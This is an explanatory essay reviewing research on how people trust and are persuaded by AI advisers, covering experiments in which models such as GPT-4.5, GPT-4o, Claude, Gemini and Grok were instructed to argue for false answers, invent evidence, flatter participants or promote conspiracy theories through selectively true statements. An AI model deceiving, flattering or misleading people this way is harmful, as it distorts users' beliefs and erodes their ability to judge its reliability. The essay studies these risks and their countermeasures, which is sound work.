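Some AI systems rate other people's claims instead of making their own. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 10. One group saw no credibility information. Another saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy. A third saw political bias ratings from GroundNews, a service that compares news coverage, and a fourth saw those ratings reversed.

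The GroundNews ratings increased average perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. ChatGPT's main advantage was a more even effect across political groups. The GroundNews ratings had a strong effect when a headline matched a participant's politics, but participants discounted them when it didn't, and the ratings were less effective among conservatives. ChatGPT's assessments also made people more willing to share headlines. The number of likes, shares and comments had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy.

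Participants rated headlines much higher when ChatGPT had labeled them accurate rather than inaccurate. Hoq and colleagues take this as evidence of AI's influence, but people might have believed the headlines ChatGPT labeled accurate anyway. A fairer test would compare each headline's ratings with those from the group that saw no credibility information, or randomly assign ChatGPT's labels to headlines. The GroundNews ratings also increased perceived accuracy, even though they describe political bias and don't directly measure whether a headline is true.

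Rating a headline as more accurate is an improvement only if the headline is true. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* found that an AI's judgement of whether news was true could influence people more than an expert's, and that incorrect AI judgements could mislead them.

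## Whether people learn which AI advisers to trust

Readers rarely open a chatbot's sources, but they could still judge it by its track record. If a chatbot has given a resident wrong answers all week, the resident has reason to doubt what it says about a congestion charge, however well it argues. Psychologists use the term "calibration" for relying more on accurate advisers and less on inaccurate ones.

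In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how much to trust AI advisers that argue in conversation. People did learn this when someone else told them the correct answers, but mostly didn't otherwise.

### Building up a record

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool would rise or fall if someone moved a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The questions were hard enough that a trial group of 90 students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

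They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers warned them that the adviser might not always be correct, but didn't disclose that it was an AI or that it had been told which answer to defend. The adviser was GPT-4.5, and it was allowed to lie.

The adviser established its track record in the first four conversations, defending the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The main outcome was persuader success, the share of people who ended up choosing the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation.

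Experiment 1 had 123 psychology students. After each conversation, they received ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer from the experiment, not from the adviser. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question each student had felt very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21.

| Adviser's record in Experiment 1 | Persuader success | Average belief change towards the adviser's answer |
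|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 48 points |
| Right half the time | 80% | 30 points |
| Always wrong | 61% | 19 points |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance, so the students had learned something, but not enough. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the opposite. A student who had spotted the pattern would have kept their own answer in the fifth conversation, but most switched, even though the adviser had been wrong all four times before. Some would have switched anyway because they were so unsure, but the researchers put that chance at about 40%.

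### Advice without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback. The adviser's record made almost no difference to its success in the fifth conversation, which was 90% if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Students often rejected a false claim but went on trusting the adviser that had made it. In the first four conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 53% of the students it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the adviser that was always right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They also got no feedback that could have confirmed their suspicions.

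This suggests that users may not gradually learn to distrust a misleading chatbot. A resident who rejects its claim that most shops near the charging zone have closed may still believe its next claim, about buses.

### An answer with no argument

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. For Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer.

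Half the students talked with the adviser as before. The others saw only a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct without giving reasons.

| Persuader success in Experiment 3 | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
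| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The pattern from the first two experiments held. With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record talked two thirds of the students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, the record again made no detectable difference, and the adviser that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive.

The bare hint helps to separate two accounts of what people learn. They might come to trust an adviser by talking with it, as they would a colleague, or they might simply learn that its answer is a useful cue, as they learn whether a weather app is worth checking. If conversation builds trust, a good record should help an adviser that can talk more than it helps a hint. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in this benefit on their main measure, which they take as consistent with the simpler account, that people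 learn whether the answer is a useful cue.

The data don't clearly support either one over the other. With feedback, a good record raised the success rate by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 for hints. The effects look more alike in terms of odds, which the researchers used for their comparison, because a good record multiplied the odds of success by roughly eight in conversation and five for hints. But this comparison is very imprecise, and the true multiplier in conversation could be anything from a third of the multiplier for hints to eight times as large. On belief change, the study's secondary measure, a good record had about twice as much effect in conversation (37 points, compared with 18 for hints), and that difference was only just statistically significant.

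The hints gave only the chatbot's verdict, while the conversations gave its full case. Across all the groups, conversations succeeded 42% of the time and hints 17%. Students this confident would have switched by chance only about 3% of the time, so the verdict alone had a little over a third of the effect of the full case. Costello and colleagues found that their conversations about conspiracy theories kept a similar share of their effect when they removed the facts. The hints may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the students who received them read that they came from an "experimental AI assistant", while the other group read only about an adviser.

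An adviser with a bad record also lost less influence when it argued its case. After feedback had exposed four errors, the hint persuaded 6% of students and the conversation 21%. The 21% is roughly ten people in a group of about 50, where chance would account for one or two. In the researchers' own test, which allowed for differences between questions, the result fell just short of significance.

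### Human advisers

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited 386 American adults online and had 123 of them act as advisers. The other 263 received advice either from one of these people or from GPT-5, without learning which. The human advisers had to defend an assigned answer, which differed from their own choice on 48% of trials. Everyone who received advice got feedback, and the advisers had been right either every time or half the time.

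Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The AI's lead is not unusual; Jones and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which AI also beat human persuaders who had a financial incentive. The new finding is that a track record affected the AI and human advisers differently.

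| Persuader success when the adviser disagreed | First conversation | Fifth, after always being right | Fifth, after being right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 50% | 51% | 45% |

The first-conversation figures come from the groups whose adviser was right half the time. The AI's success rose with a perfect record and fell with a mixed one, while the human advisers' success barely changed. The AI's drop resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

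People may expect a machine to be consistent, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to its future performance. But the human advisers also explained themselves badly. Their messages had a median length of 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants noticed that the human advisers with perfect records were rarely wrong, and rated them about as accurate as the AI. But they rated them less reliable (4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4), perhaps because a correct answer with a muddled explanation can look like luck.

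The human advisers were strangers with no training, so we can learn little from the comparison about doctors or economists. It also doesn't show that people prefer machines as such. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were no easier or harder to persuade than the rest of that group. Among people with an AI adviser, 94% identified it correctly, so too few were mistaken to make the same comparison.

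### Whether trust is lost or gained

The AI was highly persuasive from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved itself. They conclude that trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) similarly reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people in their studies formed opinions of advisers quickly, and that a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

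A rational learner who starts out trusting the adviser would show the same asymmetry. Suppose a participant begins as if they had already seen the adviser get eight out of ten questions right, and so expects it to be right 80% of the time. Each new answer then updates that tally.

| Next four answers | Tally | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| Two right, two wrong | 10 of 14 | 71% |
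| All wrong | 8 of 14 | 57% |

Four right answers raise the accuracy a participant expects by 6 points, while four wrong answers lower it by 23. The expected accuracies have the same order and similar spacing as the success rates in Experiment 1 (95%, 80% and 61%), although the starting figures here are invented. Someone who has used chatbots for years, mostly without trouble, might reasonably need to see more than four errors before they stop trusting one.

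Some results do show trust growing. In Experiment 3, advisers persuaded students in about 44% of conversations without feedback, whatever the adviser's record. Feedback raised that to 67% for the adviser that had always been right and lowered it to 21% for the one that had always been wrong, so the gain was as large as the loss. These students were hard to persuade because they were sure of their own answers, which left more room for the adviser's success rate to rise. But the feedback had also shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which is itself a reason to rely more on an adviser.

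In Experiment 4, the researchers' planned comparison showed only a small rise for the AI with a perfect record, from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. But that comparison was uneven, because the AI was defending a true answer in about 80% of the first conversations it compared and in only half of the fifth ones. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, shows a rise from 74% to 90% (see the table above). So a good record probably does make an AI more persuasive, but people give the AI most of their trust from the start.

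### Rating an adviser and following it

At the end of Experiment 1, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. Although 61% had just followed the adviser that had always been wrong, it scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right.

The timing of the ratings may help explain this. The students gave them after the fifth conversation and its feedback, so some had only just found out that the adviser had misled them again, and they may have had a higher opinion of it when they made the decision. They also had very little confidence in their own answers. Someone with no idea whether the water rises or falls may follow an adviser they distrust because they have nothing better to go on.

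Ratings also showed differences that behaviour didn't. Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 followed all three kinds of adviser equally often, but they said the one with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes. Their decisions alone would have suggested that they couldn't tell good advisers from bad.

Students were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The adviser that was always wrong had been instructed to argue for wrong answers, but students rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction out of 7 on average. A student who was certain of deceit could still have given both a high score, so a forced choice would have been a better test. The distinction matters because if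 the resident thinks the chatbot is careless with figures, they might check its figures but trust its judgement, which is the wrong response to a chatbot that works for the camera firm.

The advisers' manner may also have helped them. Jones and colleagues used another model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. The odds of success were about two and a half times as high when an AI adviser complimented the participant in its first message, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Appeals to experts or institutions were associated with failure, perhaps because the AI used them more when it met resistance. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused these differences. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still highly persuasive,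 so flattery can't be essential.

Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who said they had studied the subject were not.

### When true answers had an advantage

People could judge how much to trust an adviser without feedback if false arguments were less convincing than true ones. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive an adviser is when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. Jones and colleagues estimated it from everyone's first conversation and most people's fifth, because the adviser's record could not distort the result in those conversations. In the 677 of them where an AI disagreed with the participant, the AI persuaded the participant 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

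That average hides the influence of confidence. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the same conversations, which gives these estimates:

| Participant's confidence beforehand | Success arguing for the true answer | Success arguing for the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% | About 1 point |
| 90 | 77% | 60% | About 17 points |

Confident participants were harder to mislead when they were right but only a little harder to correct when they were wrong, which is encouraging. But participants rated their confidence at 90 or more for only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where this advantage seems to disappear.

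When there are only two possible answers, a participant who disagrees with a correct adviser must be wrong. The truth advantage could therefore come from what participants already know rather than from weaknesses in the false arguments. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, without feedback, bare hints changed minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false, whereas conversations did so 81% and 48% of the time. Knowing the right answer did not by itself protect people from a false hint, and the truth advantage appeared only when they had an argument to examine.

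Part of the advantage came from conversations in which the AI gave up its position. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together did so in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. On one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, the AI gave up more than half the time. Leaving out such conversations reduced the overall advantage from 10 points to 8, just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so users can't count on newer models to reveal that they are defending something false.

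In the fifth conversation of Experiment 4, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The truth advantage was larger for humans, but the difference could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst, succeeding 26% of the time, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves. People may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, a difficulty the AI didn't show when instructed to argue for false answers.

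### Learning from agreement

Earlier research on human judgement found that people can learn who gives good advice, even without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's work, people estimated the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's estimate and range. According to Jones and colleagues, they could have judged the adviser by very wide ranges, absurd guesses (such as dating the US constitution to 1450), or close guesses that jogged their own memory. These clues are missing when an adviser only chooses between two answers, and a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer.

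Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed a more general method. People may trust advisers who agree with them, and give more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. This can work surprisingly well. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two answers

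chance that they agree = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is 80% accurate | Agreement with an adviser who is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who were each either 80% or 60% accurate. The participants themselves were about 70% accurate. Even those who received no feedback gave more weight to the more accurate advisers.

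The bottom row of the table explains much of the contrast with the AI experiments. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had two right and two wrong, and had felt sure of all of them. Agreement therefore carried no information about the adviser, even when weighted by confidence. The students also had only four conversations with a single adviser, whereas the people judging dots saw each of four advisers about a hundred times and could compare them. The failure to learn in Experiments 2 and 3 may be close to a worst case, because in daily life people are presumably right more often than not about the things they feel sure of.

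However, agreement misleads people when an adviser shares their errors or tells them what they want to hear. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, people rated the agreeable advisers as more competent. Accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings, though it slightly affected how far the advice moved people. In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. People without feedback gave the most weight to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they already felt sure. People with feedback preferred advisers who did this less, and who were more useful because they added something the person didn't know.

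The same preference affects whom people ask for advice. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments with 360 people, who got to know two virtual advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one. Without feedback, people's preferences varied widely. A chatbot that agrees with the resident's opinions on traffic could therefore make the resident more likely to consult it as well as to trust it.

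Confidence can also keep people from noticing an adviser's poor record. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had people guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. When participants could see how accurate the adviser had been, confident advisers who were wrong lost credibility. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's performance when the adviser sounded confident. Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment avoided this problem because all its advisers were equally confident overall.

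### Students, hard questions and a single session

The finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university. The older and more varied participants in Experiment 4 did calibrate their trust in the AI, but all of them had feedback. No participants earned anything for accuracy, so they had little reason to think hard or to remember which advisers had misled them. Paying them for accuracy might have led them to use feedback better. It is less clear how payment could have helped the students without feedback, since the researchers had told them not to look anything up. Real users can look things up, although the browsing records suggest that they seldom do.

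Each experiment also took place in one session, and the conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so the changes may have faded. People who use a chatbot for months get far more evidence about it, but much of that evidence arrives late or is hard to interpret.

The advisers' records were also unusually extreme. Few chatbots are wrong every time, and a short record is weak evidence of how accurate a more realistic one is. An adviser that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting four out of four questions right, and one that is right 70% of the time still has a 24% chance. Even with perfect feedback, the resident would need dozens of answers to tell these two apart with any confidence.

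All the questions had known answers, and few people have strong views about canoes. People may defend their views on a political question, such as whether to introduce a congestion charge, more stubbornly, and they can't look up afterwards which side was right. Jones and colleagues also tested trust in each adviser with the same kind of question they had used to build its record, so their experiments can't show whether trust carries over from one subject to another. If it does, an operator could win trust with accurate bus times and then mislead people about the congestion charge.

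## Whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones

Readers rarely check a chatbot's claims, and they often don't learn how accurate it has been. They would still have some protection against being misled if false arguments were less convincing than true ones.

There are reasons to hope that true arguments persuade better than false ones. Jones and colleagues point out that people defending a false position may contradict themselves or reason badly in ways a listener can notice. True conclusions also tend to have more facts supporting them. For example, a chatbot arguing that congestion charges cut traffic can cite real measurements from several cities if the claim is true, but has to invent measurements or rely on weak ones if it is false.

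The resident may not be able to tell an invented measurement from a real one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) note in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that falsehoods might even persuade better, because a speaker who is free to invent evidence can choose whatever suits the argument. Jones and colleagues' results are mixed, since true arguments were more persuasive than false ones among confident people but had almost no advantage among unsure people.

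### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for convincing them. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

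| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's honest arguments were more effective than its dishonest ones relative to the number of answers each could change, although the dishonest ones moved accuracy by more points. Of the people who worked alone, 70% got the answer right, so there were far more people to mislead than to correct. Honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, correcting a net 41% of the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong. Dishonest arguments lowered it by 15.1 points, changing a net 22% of the 70.2% of answers that would have been right to wrong ones. For human persuaders, the same calculation gives 26% for honest arguments and 11% for dishonest ones.

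True arguments were therefore about twice as persuasive as false ones, although some of that advantage may reflect what people already knew rather than weakness in the false arguments. By the unadjusted figures, on questions that most people get right, a chatbot that always lied would do slightly more harm than an honest one would do good.

The second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with honest persuasion and 57.8% with dishonest persuasion. In effect, honest persuasion corrected 34% of wrong answers and dishonest persuasion spoiled 23% of right ones, a smaller advantage for truth than in the first experiment.

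Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but human persuaders did not. On the first question, people chose Claude's answer about 13 points more often than a human persuader's. This lead shrank by about a point per question, leaving roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came when Claude was lying.

Liu and colleagues think that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. To test this, they looked at cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People chose Claude's answer 72.6% of the time before such a case and 60.5% afterwards. There was no such drop among people who resisted a human's false argument in the same way, so the drop is less likely to reflect only how much these quiz takers knew.

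Liu and colleagues suggest that language models persuade by expressing more conviction than humans do. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more often when it used more of them. But the researchers estimate that maximizers account for only about 1.5 points of Claude's overall 7.6-point lead. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for humans. Length might account for most of the lead, though that estimate is very imprecise.

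Later evidence also counts against conviction as a general explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers than debaters and other human persuaders but was still more persuasive. Adjusting for these words did not reduce the AI's advantage.

### More claims, but a smaller share of true ones

The largest study of accuracy and persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Another model with access to web search then checked 466,769 of the factual claims. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

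The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models generally persuaded people more under instructions that led them to make more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release.

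A model's size mattered less than its later training. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which they believe were about the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the share fell when models concentrated on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
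|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one and 12.5 points less accurate. Training a model to choose the replies most likely to persuade also reduced accuracy, but by less.

The falsehoods may not be what made these models persuasive, because the number of true claims rose as well. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. It therefore made roughly 16 or more true claims, compared with fewer than 8. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

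Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a second analysis, versions that made more false claims were not detectably more persuasive than versions that made as many claims but fewer false ones. This suggests that a false claim persuades no more than a true one, though it may persuade as much. In the later comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion and with participants' sense of having learned a lot.

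A newer model has since combined high accuracy with strong persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same instruction to argue with facts on 60 of the same issues. The model made about 2.0 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of them were accurate when checked by the same method. Among participants who saw no notice about the AI, support for the policies rose by 12.6 points. The loss of accuracy in 2025 may therefore have been a weakness of those models rather than an inevitable result of making a model more persuasive.

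The two studies are not directly comparable, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade and had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. Policy issues also tend to have real evidence on both sides. An accurate chatbot can argue for or against a congestion charge, but arguing that the moon landing was a hoax should be harder.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

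Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested false conclusions more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with a model that argued for or against it. Because the participants were unsure, the researchers could try to persuade similar people in both directions. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

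In every version except the one told to be accurate, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
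| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The first two rows show no detectable truth advantage. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory worked 1.5 points better than arguing against it, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points worse to 4.0 better. A large truth advantage is therefore very unlikely, at least for people who are unsure. Among the last three models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims but raised belief the most.

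The experiments had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. Earlier work on conspiracy theories found that beliefs changed little in such groups, but most participants in that work began as believers.

True arguments did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Perhaps good evidence can settle a question, while a case for a conspiracy theory usually only makes it seem more plausible.

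True arguments also had more effect than false ones on what people said they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for the theory, that proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and even the largest increases could have been due to chance. People may need more evidence to repeat a claim publicly than to believe it privately, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

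Misled participants did not become warier of AI. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. This may be partly because the arguments for the theory matched a suspicion participants already had.

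### What happened when the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, but its arguments for them lost more than 60% of their effect.

The loss had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to the conversations where GPT-4o did not comply, but by these figures weaker arguments account for about 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost, so they mattered at least as much.

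The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers recruited a separate group for the third experiment. Those participants were about 11 years younger on average, though age did not reliably predict how much people changed their views.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to be accurate. When the researchers asked it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three recent models usually complied, so this behavior depends on how a company trains its model.

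### How true statements can mislead

GPT-4o could still increase belief in conspiracy theories while making few false claims. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, not far from the averages for all conversations.

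Suppose a chatbot tells the resident that traffic in another city fell by 20% in the year after a charge began. The figure is correct, but the chatbot doesn't mention that traffic also fell by 18% in similar cities with no charge, perhaps because fuel prices rose. The charge may have reduced traffic by only about 2%, yet a fact-checker would mark the statement as true.

Leaving out facts on one side of a question can have an even larger effect. Suppose there are ten independent facts about whether the charge works. Five of them each double the odds that it does, and the other five each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should stay at 50%. Someone who hears only the five favourable facts, and takes them for the whole picture, multiplies the odds by 2 five times:

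2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Odds of 32 to 1 correspond to 97% confidence. A fact-checker who checked every sentence would find no error, because the error lies in what the chatbot omitted. To catch it, the fact-checker would also have to find the other five facts, which requires knowing the subject.

Costello and colleagues distinguish "local" truth, the accuracy of each claim, from "global" truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. Rules against false statements protect only local truth. The AI sender in MixTalk likewise left out more unfavourable facts when it could no longer lie.

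Keeping to true statements does limit a speaker, however. If nine of the ten facts count against the charge, an accurate chatbot can offer only one to support it. This may be why GPT-4o lost so much of its power to promote conspiracy theories, most of which have little evidence for them. Skilful selection of true facts is more dangerous when the evidence is mixed, as it often is in politics.

### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

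After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read that the AI might have misled them. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

This is encouraging, but the false arguments may still have had some effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against the theory ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting level. Those who heard a false case and then a correction were therefore some 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than that group. The correction addressed specific false claims instead of the whole theory, which could explain some of the gap.

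The correction also had advantages that would be rare elsewhere. It came immediately after the deception, and the correcting model had a transcript of everything the first model had said. A correction that lists false claims would have much less to correct if the first model had misled people with true claims.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, covered a wider range of AI-generated misinformation in a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people in more recent studies rated AI-generated text as more credible but were more sceptical of false images and videos. Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people now often find false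 AI text more believable than truthful information. The studies used different texts and topics, so the trend may not be entirely due to better models.

The most consistent countermeasure was giving people corrective information before they saw the misinformation. This could be a short explanation of how AI generates text, a reminder that it makes mistakes or a prompt to think about accuracy. It lowered the misinformation's credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 4 to 11 points. Labels also reduced credibility a little on average, but their effects varied so much with wording, timing and design that the panel advises against relying on them alone.

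Most of the studies used fixed text, and most took place in the United States or Western Europe. Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that the results may understate the danger from chatbots, which can respond to a reader's objections. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Lowering the credibility of misinformation may not stop it from influencing people. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Warning participants beforehand reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's effect on their reasoning. Debunking the article did reduce the effect, but only a warning combined with debunking removed it completely.

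### What remains of the evidence view

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that AI persuaded people much less when it argued without facts and reasoning. The experiments with false arguments are compatible with that finding, provided that "facts" means statements people accept as facts. But they undermine the idea that an argument's success is a sign of its quality. Someone who is unsure about a conspiracy theory and finds a chatbot's case for it convincing has learned very little about whether the theory is true.

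True arguments had a clearer advantage over false ones when speakers had to be accurate than when listeners had to detect lies. This supports part of the view that credibility comes from checkable claims. If training or outside checks keep a chatbot from lying, false conclusions become harder to defend, even when its users check nothing. But users may not know which chatbots have such limits, so they may still trust the wrong ones.

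The evidence view also explains opinions better than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which AI asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the first, instructing the AI to provide information increased support for a petition's cause by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it increased the share who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second, information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16 points.

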